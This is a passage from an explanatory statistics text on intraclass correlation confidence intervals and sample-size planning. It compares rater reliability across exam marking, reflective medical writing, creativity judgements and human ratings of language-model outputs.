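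A safer reading is that the interval contains every value of the true ICC that a statistical test would not reject at the 5 per cent level. The standard formulas come from this idea.

### The interval for consistency

The consistency ICC, *I* / (*I* + *E*), depends only on how large the item variance *I* is relative to the residual variance *E*. The data contain a direct estimate of that ratio. In the six-by-four example, the mean square between targets (11.24) estimates 4*I* + *E* and the residual mean square (1.02) estimates *E*. Dividing one by the other gives *F*₀ = 11.03, which estimates

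$$\theta = \frac{kI + E}{E} = 1 + \frac{kI}{E}$$

where *k* is the number of raters. If the item effects and residuals follow normal distributions, *F*₀/θ follows an *F* distribution, the standard distribution for a ratio of two independent variance estimates. Its shape depends on two *degrees of freedom*, which count the independent pieces of information behind each estimate. With *n* items they are *n* − 1 and (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1), here 5 and 15. The shape doesn't depend on the unknown variances, which is what makes the method work.

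An *F* variable with 5 and 15 degrees of freedom falls between 0.156 and 3.58 in 95 per cent of samples. The interval therefore keeps every θ for which 11.03/θ is in that range, from 11.03/3.58 = 3.08 up to 11.03/0.156, or about 71. Since the ICC equals (θ − 1)/(θ + *k* − 1), the bounds are

$$\frac{3.08 - 1}{3.08 + 3} = 0.34 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{71 - 1}{71 + 3} = 0.95$$

The estimate of 0.71 is closer to the upper bound than to the lower one, as is usual for a high ICC, because the coefficient cannot exceed 1. For the mean of all four judges, the ICC is 1 − 1/θ, and the same two values of θ give bounds of 0.68 and 0.99. *Interrater Reliability (Confidence Intervals)*, a set of statistics notes with R code, derives the interval for the one-way design by the same argument.

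The formula also assumes that every rater's scores have the same variance and that every pair of raters has the same covariance. *ci.icc*, the help page for an R function that computes the interval, calls this condition "parallel measurements". A rater who only awards 3s and 4s while colleagues use the whole scale violates it.

### The interval for absolute agreement

The agreement ICC has the severity variance *S* in its denominator as well, so its interval has to allow for error in three mean squares rather than two. Shrout and Fleiss use an approximation based on work by the statistician Franklin Satterthwaite. For any trial value ρ of the true ICC, the mean square between targets should be about

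$$a \times MS_{\text{judges}} + b \times MS_{\text{residual}}, \qquad a = \frac{k\rho}{n(1-\rho)}, \quad b = 1 + (n-1)a$$

The method compares the observed 11.24 with this sum and keeps the values of ρ for which the ratio is unremarkable. The sum mixes two mean squares, so its degrees of freedom are a compromise:

$$\nu = \frac{(a\,MS_{\text{judges}} + b\,MS_{\text{residual}})^2}{\dfrac{(a\,MS_{\text{judges}})^2}{k-1} + \dfrac{(b\,MS_{\text{residual}})^2}{(n-1)(k-1)}}$$

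At the estimate of 0.29, the judges contribute 8.84 to the sum and the residual contributes 2.41. Because the larger part comes from only four judges, and so has three degrees of freedom, ν is 4.8, compared with 15 for consistency. This raises the upper cut-off of the *F* distribution from 3.58 to 7.50, and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.76.

More targets would not fix this. Even if the same four judges scored an unlimited number of targets, so that we knew *I* and *E* exactly, our estimate of how much judges in general differ in severity would still be based on only four people. A severity variance estimated at 5.24 from four judges is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.7 to 73, so the interval for the ICC would still run from 0.03 to 0.49. With 20 judges and the same estimated variance, it would run from 0.17 to 0.39.

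Stata's manual gives intervals for all six forms of the coefficient on these data.

| Form | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | 0.17 | −0.13 to 0.72 |
| ICC(2,1), agreement | 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.76 |
| ICC(3,1), consistency | 0.71 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| ICC(1,4) | 0.44 | −0.88 to 0.91 |
| ICC(2,4), agreement | 0.62 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| ICC(3,4), consistency | 0.91 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to each bound converts a single-rater interval into an average-rater one. For agreement with four raters, the bound of 0.0188 becomes 4 × 0.0188 / (1 + 3 × 0.0188) = 0.07.

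### How many items and raters a study needs

Bonett (2002), in *Sample size requirements for estimating intraclass correlations with desired precision*, worked out roughly how many items a study needs for an interval of a chosen width. In large samples, the variance of an estimated single-rater ICC is approximately

$$\frac{2(1-\rho)^2\,(1 + (k-1)\rho)^2}{k(k-1)(n-1)}$$

and a 95 per cent interval is about 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide. Setting that width equal to *w* and solving for *n* gives the planning formula:

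$$n = \frac{8z^2(1-\rho)^2\,(1+(k-1)\rho)^2}{k(k-1)w^2} + 1, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Bonett's example has four raters, an expected ICC of 0.85 and a desired interval width of 0.2. The formula gives 19.2 items, which matches the figure R Documentation's *Sample size or precision for an intraclass correlation* quotes from Bonett. The formula also reproduces the example in *size.ci.icc*, the help page for another R function, where three raters, an ICC of 0.70 and a width of 0.2 require 68 items. With two raters and an expected ICC of 0.7 or more, Bonett suggests adding 5ρ items.

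These are the requirements when the true ICC is 0.5.

| Raters | Width with 30 items | Items needed for a width of 0.2 | Total ratings for a width of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 218 | 436 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 130 | 390 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 102 | 408 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 88 | 440 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 66 | 660 |

Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and at least three raters. With 30 items and three raters, an estimated ICC of 0.5 has a confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.70. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many items.

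Using three raters requires the fewest ratings in total. Walter, Eliasziw and Donner, using a different planning method, also found that two or three ratings per item minimize the total when reliability is about 0.4 or higher. AgreeStat, which publishes handbooks on rater agreement, advises that after the fifth rater, adding items improves precision faster than adding raters.

This advice assumes that differences in rater severity are not the main problem. Bonett's formula does not contain *S*, so it suits consistency coefficients, or agreement coefficients when the raters are about equally severe. If the raters differ in severity as much as the judges in the six-by-four example, an agreement coefficient needs more raters rather than more items.

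The ICC also affects the width. With three raters and 30 items, the interval is about 0.47 wide when the true ICC is 0.2, 0.30 wide when it is 0.7 and 0.12 wide when it is 0.9. A planner who doesn't know what ICC to expect can use the value that requires the most items, which is about 0.26 for three raters, 0.33 for four and 0.43 for ten, according to *size.ci.icc*. An optimistic guess can leave a study with too few items. The 20 items in Bonett's example give a width of 0.2 if the ICC is 0.85, but about 0.46 if it is 0.5.

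AgreeStat concludes that training raters before the study is likely to help, since better agreement narrows the interval. This is correct, but the result then applies only to raters who have had the training.

### A worked case: rating design ideas made with AI

*Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* (Lin, 2026) reports two ICCs, one very high and one much lower, from the same three raters and 32 students. The students were undergraduates at a design department in Taiwan. Each designed a temple-inspired product for young people twice, once alone and once with the language model ChatGPT-4o and the image generator Midjourney v6. The three raters, two senior design experts and an industry practitioner, scored the work independently on five-level scales.

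The raters first used six criteria, such as problem framing and innovation, to score the record of how each design developed. This record contained mind maps, notes and sketches from the unaided sessions, and prompts, generated text and images from the AI-assisted ones. They then scored the final concept sheets on form, material, colour, pattern and style. Each sheet showed the finished idea with a title, a short description and a picture.

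| What the raters scored | Mean of three raters | One rater |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the ideation process | 0.954 (0.918 to 0.976) | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.93) |
| Final concept sheets | 0.536 (0.166 to 0.758) | 0.28 (0.06 to 0.51) |

Lin published the first column, which contains consistency coefficients. The second follows from the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse.

Readers can check the intervals using the *F* ratios in the paper. For the concept sheets, *F*₀ is 2.156 with 31 and 62 degrees of freedom, and the upper cut-off is about 1.80. The smallest plausible θ is therefore 2.156/1.80 = 1.20. This gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/1.20 = 0.17, which matches the published one after rounding. For the ideation record, *F*₀ is 21.929, so the lower bound is above 0.9.

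Here, "one rater" means one rater's average score for each student, because Lin averaged each rater's scores over all the criteria and both conditions before computing the ICCs. Each average combines 12 scores for the ideation record or 10 for the concept sheets. Averaging reduces random error, so a single score on a single criterion is probably less reliable than the table suggests. The ICC of 0.28 for concept sheets is low even after averaging.

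The averaging also means that neither coefficient measures how well the raters agreed about the effect of AI. Lin's main findings are differences between conditions. Unaided work averaged 4.66 for innovation and AI-assisted work 3.40, while for problem framing AI-assisted work scored higher, 4.64 to 2.94. If one rater gives a student's unaided work 5 and the AI-assisted work 3, and another gives them 3 and 5, the raters disagree completely about whether AI helped. But both averages are 4, which would count as perfect agreement. The 0.954 shows that the raters largely agreed on which students did better overall. Measuring their agreement about the effect of AI would require an ICC for each criterion, computed from the differences between each student's two scores. Lin acknowledges that the study did not estimate reliability for individual criteria, and that the raters could probably recognise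 the AI-assisted material.

The gap between the two coefficients looks real, since the intervals are far apart. Lin suggests that visual judgements depend more on personal taste. The students' finished sheets may also have been more alike in quality than their working records, which would lower the ICC even if the raters disagreed no more. Distinguishing these explanations would require more than the coefficient.

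For the concept sheets, the width of the interval matters more than the estimate, because a pilot with an interval this wide gives almost no guidance on how many raters to use. Suppose someone wants to repeat the exercise with enough raters for their mean rating to have a reliability of 0.75. They would need eight raters based on the estimate of 0.28, three based on the upper bound of 0.51, and 46 based on the lower bound of 0.06, which Shrout and Fleiss would advise a planner to use.

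### Poor, moderate, good and excellent

Reports often describe an ICC with a word. Many take the word from Koo and Li's scale, but others use cut-offs that the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti proposed in 1994.

| ICC | Koo and Li | Cicchetti |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | Poor | Fair |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | Moderate | Fair |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | Moderate | Good |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | Good | Excellent |
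| Above 0.90 | Excellent | Excellent |

An ICC of 0.76 is "excellent" on one scale and only "good" on the other, so a label means little unless the report names the scale.

Koo and Li recommend applying their labels to the confidence interval rather than the estimate, but people who borrow the labels often leave out this rule. An interval from 0.83 to 0.94 is "good to excellent", and one from 0.92 to 0.99 is "excellent" because even its lower bound is above 0.9. By this rule, the reliability of the average score for Lin's concept sheets is "poor to good". On Cicchetti's scale, the same interval runs from "poor" to "excellent".

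The single-judge consistency of 0.71 in the six-by-four example would be labelled "moderate" on its own, but its interval spans all four of Koo and Li's labels. We can also test the 0.5 cut-off directly. If the true ICC were 0.5, θ would be 5 with four judges, and dividing the observed *F* of 11.03 by 5 gives 2.2. With 5 and 15 degrees of freedom, chance alone produces an *F* at least that large about 11 per cent of the time, so the data do not establish that the true value exceeds even 0.5.

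Most studies are too small for the labels to be as precise as they sound. The "good" band is only 0.15 wide. With three raters and a true ICC of 0.825, the middle of the band, a study needs 50 items for its confidence interval to be that narrow.

AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation & Multivariate Analysis* also applies the labels to the true ICC, and suggests a way to choose one of them. Its example has four sets of lung-function readings from 15 children, with an ICC of 0.752 and an interval from 0.557 to 0.894. From the *F* distribution, the chapter assigns a probability of 0.02 to "excellent", 0.52 to "good", 0.46 to "moderate" and 0.01 to "poor". It then adds these up, starting with "excellent", and chooses the label at which the total passes 0.95, which here is "moderate". These are not strictly probabilities about the true ICC, for the same reason that the 95 per cent isn't. The rule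 is still sensible, because it amounts to choosing the label that contains a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound.

Both sets of cut-offs are only guidelines. Koo and Li themselves write that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, and Liljequist and colleagues note that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on what the method is for. The labels also depend on every choice made in calculating the coefficient. In the six-by-four example, averaging four judges moves the label from "moderate" to "excellent". A better threshold is based on how often scores this noisy would lead to a wrong decision, such as passing someone who should fail or ranking the wrong poem first.

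### Two reasons for a low lower bound

Consider two invented studies, each with three raters and a consistency ICC for one rater.

| | Poems | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 300 | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Study 2 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.13 to 0.83 |

The studies have the same lower bound but call for different responses. In study 1, every value in the interval is low, so the raters disagree, at least relative to how much the poems differ. Rating another 300 poems would only confirm this. The organisers need to change something else, such as the rubric or the number of raters they average over.

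We don't yet know how reliable the individual raters in study 2 are. They might be nearly useless or very good, so it would be wrong to report either that they "showed poor reliability" or that 0.52 is a settled figure. A more precise estimate would require more poems, about 124 for an interval 0.2 wide.

The upper bound is what separates the two cases. If it is also too low for the intended use, the study has shown a problem. If it is comfortably high, the study was too small. Lin's concept sheets are a mixture. Even the upper bound of 0.51 for one rater is modest, so the evidence against relying on a single rater is fairly strong. Whether the mean of three raters is adequate remains open, since that interval runs from 0.17 to 0.76. (These judgements concern the scores of individual items. A comparison of AI systems uses averages over many items, which can be dependable even when the individual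 scores are not.)

The *p*-value that software prints beside an ICC usually tests only whether the true value is zero. For the concept sheets it is 0.005, which is strong evidence that the raters agreed better than chance but doesn't show whether they agreed well enough.

### Negative bounds

In the six-by-four example, the one-way interval starts at −0.13 for a single judge and at −0.88 for the mean of four judges. The estimate itself can also fall below zero, as it did for the six unremarkable poems. This happens whenever items' average scores differ by less than expected from the noise in the ratings.

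Stata's manual describes the common practice of replacing a negative lower bound with zero. If the true ICC can't be negative, this removes only impossible values from the interval. The analyst should still keep the original number, because replacing a bound of −0.88 with zero hides how little the data constrain the ICC.

### Bootstraps that resample only the items

When a design is too irregular for the standard formulas, analysts often use a *bootstrap*. The simplest version draws a new set of items at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ICC. After thousands of these draws, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

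Resampling only the items keeps the same raters in every draw. In the six-by-four example, judge 2 would be the strict one each time, so the interval would reflect almost none of the uncertainty about how strict other judges might be. With thousands of targets, it would become very narrow around 0.29, while the interval for judges in general would still run from about 0.03 to 0.49, as the earlier calculation showed. This method is reasonable if the same raters will do all the future scoring, but not if the result is meant to apply to other raters.

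A better method simulates the whole study. The analyst estimates the variance components, uses them to simulate new item effects, rater effects and residuals, and recalculates the ICC for each simulated dataset. *Interrater Reliability (Confidence Intervals)* demonstrates this with 21 raters who scored 20 speakers. In a one-way model, the *F* formula gives an interval from 0.43 to 0.75 for a single rater. Three ways of computing an interval from the simulated ICCs give 0.43 to 0.76, 0.45 to 0.79 and 0.37 to 0.71. For the mean of all 21 raters in a two-way model, one of the three methods produces an upper bound of 1.003, which is impossible for an ICC. A report that uses a bootstrap should therefore state what it resampled and which kind of interval it computed.

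### Errors in the software

Widely used programs have printed wrong intervals. William Revelle, who wrote the R package *psych*, records several cases in R Documentation. SPSS 9 and 10 gave bounds for the agreement ICC of a mean rating that did not match Shrout and Fleiss's. Revelle thinks the programmers used a formula from McGraw and Wong's 1996 article without the correction the journal printed later that year. Later releases, such as version 15, appear to have fixed the problem. According to IBM, which now owns SPSS, the correction did not affect the definition of the agreement coefficient. Such an error is easy to miss because the estimate looks right and only the interval is wrong.

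Some versions of the *psych* package had a different problem. They left 5 per cent in each tail of the distribution instead of 2.5 per cent, so their 95 per cent intervals were actually 90 per cent intervals. Revelle introduced the error in version 1.4.2, thinking it was a correction. The correct calculation later returned, but Revelle removed it again in version 1.9.5, in May 2019. Version 2.2.2 restored the correct calculation in March 2022, after comments from another researcher. R Documentation's *News for Package 'psych'* (2026) lists no further change to these intervals between June 2023 and May 2026.

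On the six-by-four data, the mistake narrows the consistency interval from 0.34–0.95 to 0.41–0.93. A published interval from *psych* from those three years is probably too narrow. If the design is crossed and the coefficient measures consistency, readers can recompute the interval from the estimate and the numbers of items and raters.

New programs can also get the interval wrong. The R package *ICCDesign* first appeared on 27 May 2026, and six days later its developers released a version that corrected the interval calculation and the Satterthwaite degrees of freedom (R-universe, 2026). An analyst can use the six-by-four example to check a program's intervals as well as its estimates. If the consistency interval starts at 0.41 instead of 0.34, the program used the wrong tail probabilities.

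## How much less consistently open-ended work is scored

In the invented example at the start, the ICC was lower for poems than for arithmetic partly because the poems were closer together in quality. In a real study, a low ICC for poems may mean that raters disagree more about them, that the poems differed less, or both. School examinations offer the best way to separate these explanations, because examiners mark mathematics and literature under similar procedures and their disagreements are recorded in marks.

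### Seeded scripts and definitive grades

Pupils in England take GCSE examinations at about 16 and A levels at about 18, with an optional AS examination halfway between. Examiners mark many of the papers on screen, and the exam boards mix in answers, called *seeds*, that senior examiners have already marked. Seeds typically make up about 5 per cent of the work, and examiners cannot tell them from ordinary answers. The boards use seeds mainly to catch examiners who have drifted from the standard, but the results also show how far each examiner's mark falls from the senior examiners' "definitive" mark.

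Ofqual, which regulates these examinations, used the record to estimate how often candidates receive the right grade. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira) analysed 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all of them from seeds. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each question, find the mean and variance of the examiner's mark minus the definitive mark.
2. Add the means and the variances over all the questions in a qualification, on the assumption that errors on different questions are independent.
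3. Treat the total error as normally distributed, and work out for each possible total mark how likely the candidate is to stay within the same grade.
4. Average these probabilities over the candidates who actually took the qualification.

The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature qualification. The probability of coming within one grade of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification.

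Suppose the error in a candidate's total has a standard deviation of 3 marks, and each grade spans 10 marks. A candidate in the middle of a grade gets the definitive grade about 90 per cent of the time, and one on a boundary gets it about half the time. For candidates spread evenly across the grade, the average is 76 per cent. If each grade spanned 20 marks, the average would be 88 per cent, although the marking would be no more consistent.

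We can also use this simplified calculation to estimate the marking error from the probability. If candidates are spread evenly, the marking has no overall bias, and we ignore the top and bottom grades, a probability of 0.96 corresponds to a marking error of about a twentieth of a grade, and 0.52 to nearly two thirds of a grade.

These probabilities can't be converted to ICCs without data that Ofqual did not publish. An ICC compares disagreement between raters with the variance between items, whereas the definitive-grade probability depends on how large the disagreement is relative to the distance between grade boundaries. The probability will therefore be low for a paper that doesn't spread candidates out, even if its examiners are careful. It also compares each examiner's mark with one official mark instead of with other examiners' marks. Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers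 have more than one legitimate mark, and that the probabilities would be somewhat higher if the boards recorded them all.

### The same scripts, marked by whole teams

A companion study, *Marking consistency studies* by Holmes, Morin and colleagues, leaves grade boundaries out of the comparison. The researchers recruited teams of up to about eight examiners for 23 papers in seven combinations of subject and level. Everyone on a team marked the same 100 scripts (a crossed design). They then measured how far each examiner's total was from that of the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper.

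The table gives the standard deviation of those differences as a percentage of the marks available. It covers the 15 papers that also have seeding data.

| Examination | Seeds | Same 100 scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics GCSE | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Biology GCSE | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| English language GCSE | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Economics A level | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| English literature GCSE | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| English literature AS | 8.9 | 11.4 |
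| History AS | 11.2 | 14.8 |

On a paper worth 100 marks, an examiner's total would typically differ from the principal examiner's by about 2 marks in mathematics and about 15 in history. The two methods rank the papers in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.94), but the seeds give smaller differences in every subject except economics. Holmes and colleagues suggest that this is partly because boards rarely choose seeds that are hard to mark. The examiners in the study also knew that no candidate's grade depended on their marks, which may have made them less careful.

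These figures measure disagreement directly, and they show that the gap comes from the marking rather than a narrow range of work. Disagreement is nearly eight times as large in history as in mathematics, so the history scripts would have to be spread nearly eight times as widely to match the ICC of mathematics. If the mathematics scripts had a standard deviation of 15 per cent of the marks, the history scripts would need one of about 117 per cent. This is impossible, because the maximum is 50 per cent, reached when half the candidates score zero and the other half score full marks.

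The history marks still have some value. If the scripts in both subjects had that standard deviation of 15 per cent, and the principal examiner's marks were as noisy as the other examiners', a single examiner's agreement ICC would be about 0.99 in mathematics and 0.67 in history. When candidates differ a lot, a large difference in examiner disagreement produces a moderate difference in reliability.

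The study probably understates the gap for English. After the marking, the principal examiners rated a sample of each colleague's marks, and Holmes and colleagues excluded anyone who received the worst rating. This removed 21 of the 91 examiners recruited for English papers and none of the 24 recruited for mathematics. The averages also hide differences between papers in the same subject. The spread ranged from 6.3 to 11.7 per cent across the four boards' English language papers, but only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent across the three mathematics papers.

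Senior examiners were only slightly closer to the principal examiner's marks. Team leaders' totals differed from the principal examiner's by an average of 6.6 per cent of the marks, and assistant examiners' by 7.4 per cent. Splitting each script between examiners helped more in some subjects. Holmes and colleagues simulated having different examiners mark different questions, so that one person's severity affected only part of a total. The spread fell by 15 per cent in English language but by only 2 per cent in mathematics, where examiners differed little in severity.

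### A geometry paper from 1913

For their 1912 study, *Reliability of the Grading of High-School Work in English*, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two pupils' English papers to American high schools and asked teachers to mark them out of 100. More than a hundred teachers replied. Their marks ranged from 64 to 98 for one paper and from 50 to 97 for the other.

Because the subject could have explained this, Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise with a geometry paper in *Reliability of Grading Work in Mathematics* (1913). The marks varied even more, with different teachers giving the same paper marks below 30 and above 90.

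The geometry paper's problems had correct solutions, but the schools had no common rule for marking partly correct proofs, so it was not an objective task in the sense used here. One teacher might give nothing for a proof with a false step, while another gave most of the marks for the sound steps around it. Some also took neatness and form into account. Modern GCSE mathematics papers consist mostly of questions worth a few marks each, with a scheme that fixes the credit for each step, and this seems to account for much of the difference between 1913 and 2017.

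The ranges are hard to compare with modern figures. A range depends on the two most extreme markers, so it tends to widen as more markers take part. A single marked paper also can't yield an ICC, because calculating one requires variance between papers.

### Reflective writing

Medical schools often ask students to write about an experience with a patient and what they learned from it. There is no answer key for such work, but raters can use a detailed rubric. *Fostering and Evaluating Reflective Capacity in Medical Education* describes one called REFLECT, which Wald, Borkan and colleagues developed at Brown University. A rater reads the whole narrative, examines individual phrases against criteria such as attention to emotions, and then assigns it to one of four levels, from "habitual action" to "critical reflection". The rater must defend the choice with examples from the text.

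Wald and colleagues tested successive versions in five small studies.

| Study | Narratives | Ratings of each | ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 10 | 3 | 0.748 |
| Second version | 10 | 3 | 0.455 |
| Second version, surgery students | 10 | 3 | 0.376 |
| Third version | 10 | 3 | 0.508 |
| Third version, final analysis | 60 | 2 | 0.632 |

Wald and colleagues do not state in the published article whether these are agreement or consistency coefficients, but they also report Cronbach's alpha, which equals the consistency ICC for the mean of all the raters. Converting each alpha to a single rater with the Spearman-Brown formula reproduces the ICCs in the table, so they measure consistency. The last alpha, 0.774, reproduces its ICC only if the number of raters is set to two, which fits the design, since four people shared the work and two of them scored each narrative.

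Ten narratives are too few to show that the rubric got worse and then recovered, as the table might suggest. By the formula for consistency, the 0.748 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.44 to 0.92, and the 0.376 has one from about −0.01 to 0.76. Wald and colleagues mention small samples among the possible reasons for the changes, along with insufficient training and unclear definitions. The final figure is more dependable, with an interval of very roughly 0.45 to 0.76. Wald and colleagues call it adequate, but recommend using the rubric to give students feedback and not to grade them.

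Moniz and colleagues (2015), in *Considerations in the use of reflective writing for student assessment*, tested the same rubric more rigorously. Four trained raters scored four pieces of writing from each of 107 medical students. The alphas for the mean of the four raters were between 0.72 and 0.82, which correspond to single-rater ICCs of 0.39 to 0.53. The score of an individual essay was acceptably reliable when averaged over four or five raters.

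Students who wrote one reflective essay often wrote others that were not reflective. The correlation between a student's scores on different essays was only 0.23, even after averaging over the four raters. Putting 0.23 into the Spearman-Brown formula, with essays in place of raters, gives a reliability of 0.54 for four essays and 0.81 for 14. Moniz and colleagues estimate that a school would need about 14 essays per student. An ICC for raters applies only to what they rated, in this case an essay. A school that wants to grade the student must also account for variation between that student's essays, which adding raters will not reduce.

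Kassab and colleagues (2020) had more success with a different instrument and whole portfolios of reflective writing. In *Construct validity of an instrument for assessment of reflective writing-based portfolios*, two raters scored the portfolios of 135 medical students on three occasions. The mean of the six scores had a reliability of 0.75, with differences in severity counted as error.

Differences between students accounted for about 47 per cent of the variance in a single score, so a single-rater ICC would be about 0.47. The average of six fully independent ratings of that quality would have a reliability of 0.84. The actual reliability is lower because the six scores came from only two people, and each rater's lasting likes and dislikes, which accounted for about 18 per cent of the variance, affected their scores on every occasion.

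### Poems judged by experts and by students

Psychologists who study creativity usually score poems, stories and drawings with the *Consensual Assessment Technique*, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Judges who know the field work independently and rate each piece relative to the others in the set. They receive no rubric or definition of creativity. The technique relies on experts sharing a sense of what is creative, and the researcher checks this by calculating how well the judges agree.

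Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) tested whether the judges need to be experts. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, ten experts and 106 college students rated the creativity of 205 poems. Alpha was 0.83 for the experts and 0.94 for the students.

Alpha describes the reliability of a whole group's mean score, and the students' alpha was higher because there were 106 of them and only 10 experts. Per rater, the consistency ICC is 0.83 / (10 − 9 × 0.83) = 0.33 for an expert and 0.94 / (106 − 105 × 0.94) = 0.13 for a student. Matching the reliability of ten experts would take about 33 students.

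A large enough crowd of students can still produce very stable averages, but in this study the students' mean ratings correlated at only 0.22 with the experts'. Noise in the two averages can't explain this, because the standard correction for noise, dividing by the square root of the product of the two alphas, raises the correlation only to 0.25. To the extent that the students agreed with one another, they agreed about a different quality from the one the experts saw. Anyone who replaces a few experts with many cheap raters should therefore check the averages against some expert ratings as well as report a reliability.

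Even 0.33 is far below the figures for REFLECT. The experts had no rubric, but the studies also differ in their texts, raters and questions, so the lack of a rubric may not explain the gap.

### Outputs of language models

Recent studies of model writing report some of the lowest reliability figures. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, collected 200 short literary texts in Persian, many of them a single sentence. People wrote half of the texts, and GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chat model, wrote the other half. Five graduate students, all native speakers, attended a calibration session and then scored every text from 1 to 3 on six criteria. The rubric described each score, so that a 1 for originality, for example, meant the text contained a recognisable cliché or a highly predictable pair of words.

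Modarres and colleagues published agreement ICCs for the mean of the five raters. The second column of figures converts them to one rater.

| Criterion | Mean of five raters | One rater |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 0.557 | 0.20 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.491 | 0.16 |
| Overall creativity | 0.489 | 0.16 |
| Emotion | 0.415 | 0.12 |
| Attractiveness | 0.399 | 0.12 |
| Originality | 0.395 | 0.12 |

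At least four fifths of the variance in a single rater's scores on every criterion is noise. It would take the average of 31 raters' scores to measure originality with a reliability of 0.80.

The order of the criteria is only weak evidence that raters agree better about things they can point to. Elaboration, the most concrete criterion, has the highest reliability, but each single-rater figure could be off by about 0.06 in either direction, even without the uncertainty about severity. Fluency was no more reliable than overall creativity, although the rubric told raters to count clauses or ideas. Originality had the lowest reliability even though its rubric was quite specific. A three-point scale also discards information, since a rater who finds one text slightly fresher than another often has to give both the same score.

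Raters don't necessarily agree more about longer texts. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of books by ten language models, averaging 49,000 words, to test methods for identifying which model wrote a text. As a side check on quality, ten volunteers rated one book from each model. For each book, they read five passages and used five-point scales to answer five questions about each passage and five about the book as a whole. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.17.

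Shetty and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of the task and the length of the books. They add that most disagreements were minor, since 70 per cent of ratings were within one point of each other. But raters could match that figure by chance. If two raters ignored the books and drew their scores at random, with a 3 per cent chance of a 1, 10 per cent of a 2, 25 per cent of a 3, 37 per cent of a 4 and 25 per cent of a 5, they would come within one point of each other 70 per cent of the time. The study's averages were mostly between 3.3 and 4.4, so the real scores may have been bunched in much the same way. For comparison, the international studies of six-mark examination questions that Rhead and colleagues reviewed found 87 to 98 per cent of marks within one mark.

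Shetty and colleagues meant the check only to confirm that the books were reasonable. An alpha of 0.17 from ten books is weak evidence of how reliably people could judge long fiction if they read all of it.

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates language models on both creative and logical tasks. Three people rated each item in samples of the models' outputs, except for short stories, which had expert ratings from an earlier study. Hou and colleagues report Fleiss's kappa, weighted for scores on a graded scale.

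| What the raters judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Unusual uses for everyday objects | 0.65 (weighted) |
| Short stories, on five criteria | 0.40 to 0.66 |
| Answers to open questions, on three criteria | 0.42 to 0.45 (weighted) |
| Techniques that appear in a computer program | 0.47 |
| Whether a mathematical solution is novel | 0.45 |

The bottom of this range is artificial because Hou and colleagues kept only measures with a kappa of at least 0.40. They dropped originality from the open questions because it fell below that threshold, and left out two types of question, including story writing, after the annotators found them very subjective. The table therefore shows agreement only for the creative criteria that met the threshold.

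Hou and colleagues considered mathematical correctness objective and did not measure human agreement on it, so their results can't show whether people agree more on correctness than on open-ended work. The 0.91 listed beside correctness in their results is a model judge's accuracy compared with human verdicts, which is not comparable with a kappa.

The last two rows of the table concern work in logical subjects, yet raters agreed no better on it than on stories. In one, raters decided whether a proposed solution to a mathematical problem differed in substance from the known ones, which is a matter of judgement even when the solution is plainly correct. In the other, raters ticked the techniques in a program from a list, such as recursion or sorting. The kappa of 0.47 suggests that they drew the boundaries of the techniques differently. As with the geometry paper, agreement depends on having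 a settled rule for answering the question, which a logical subject doesn't guarantee.

Annotators can also agree well when they score model writing. For *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 36 annotators with a background in writing and trained them on written guidelines. The annotators scored texts from 1 to 5 in tasks such as filling a gap in a passage, revising a draft and writing a complete piece. Their kappa was 0.71, higher than any figure in *CreativityPrism*.

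The annotators' expertise and training may explain their agreement, but so may the wide range of quality in the texts. For each of 200 instructions, the annotators saw the work of nine models, and the benchmark included both leading systems and small ones. Automated scores for complete pieces ranged from 3.5 for the weakest model to 7.7 for the strongest. If the annotators had scored nine texts from equally good models, their kappa would probably have been lower.

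### The figures side by side

The next table lists the ICCs on the single-rater scale, from highest to lowest. It includes two studies from earlier sections, Lin's study of design students and Huang and colleagues' study of teams proposing products.

| Work | Source | Raters per item | Form | ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of design ideation | Lin | 3 | Consistency | 0.87 |
| Reflective narratives, final analysis | Wald and colleagues | 2 | Consistency | 0.63 |
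| Reflective narratives, development | Wald and colleagues | 3 | Consistency | 0.38 to 0.75 |
| Reflective portfolios | Kassab and colleagues | 2 | Agreement | 0.47 |
| Reflective essays | Moniz and colleagues | 4 | Consistency | 0.39 to 0.53 |
| Poems, expert raters | Kaufman and colleagues | 10 | Consistency | 0.33 |
| Design concept sheets | Lin | 3 | Consistency | 0.28 |
| Product proposals | Huang and colleagues | 4 | Agreement | 0.17 |
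| Short Persian texts | Modarres and colleagues | 5 | Agreement | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| Poems, student raters | Kaufman and colleagues | 106 | Consistency | 0.13 |

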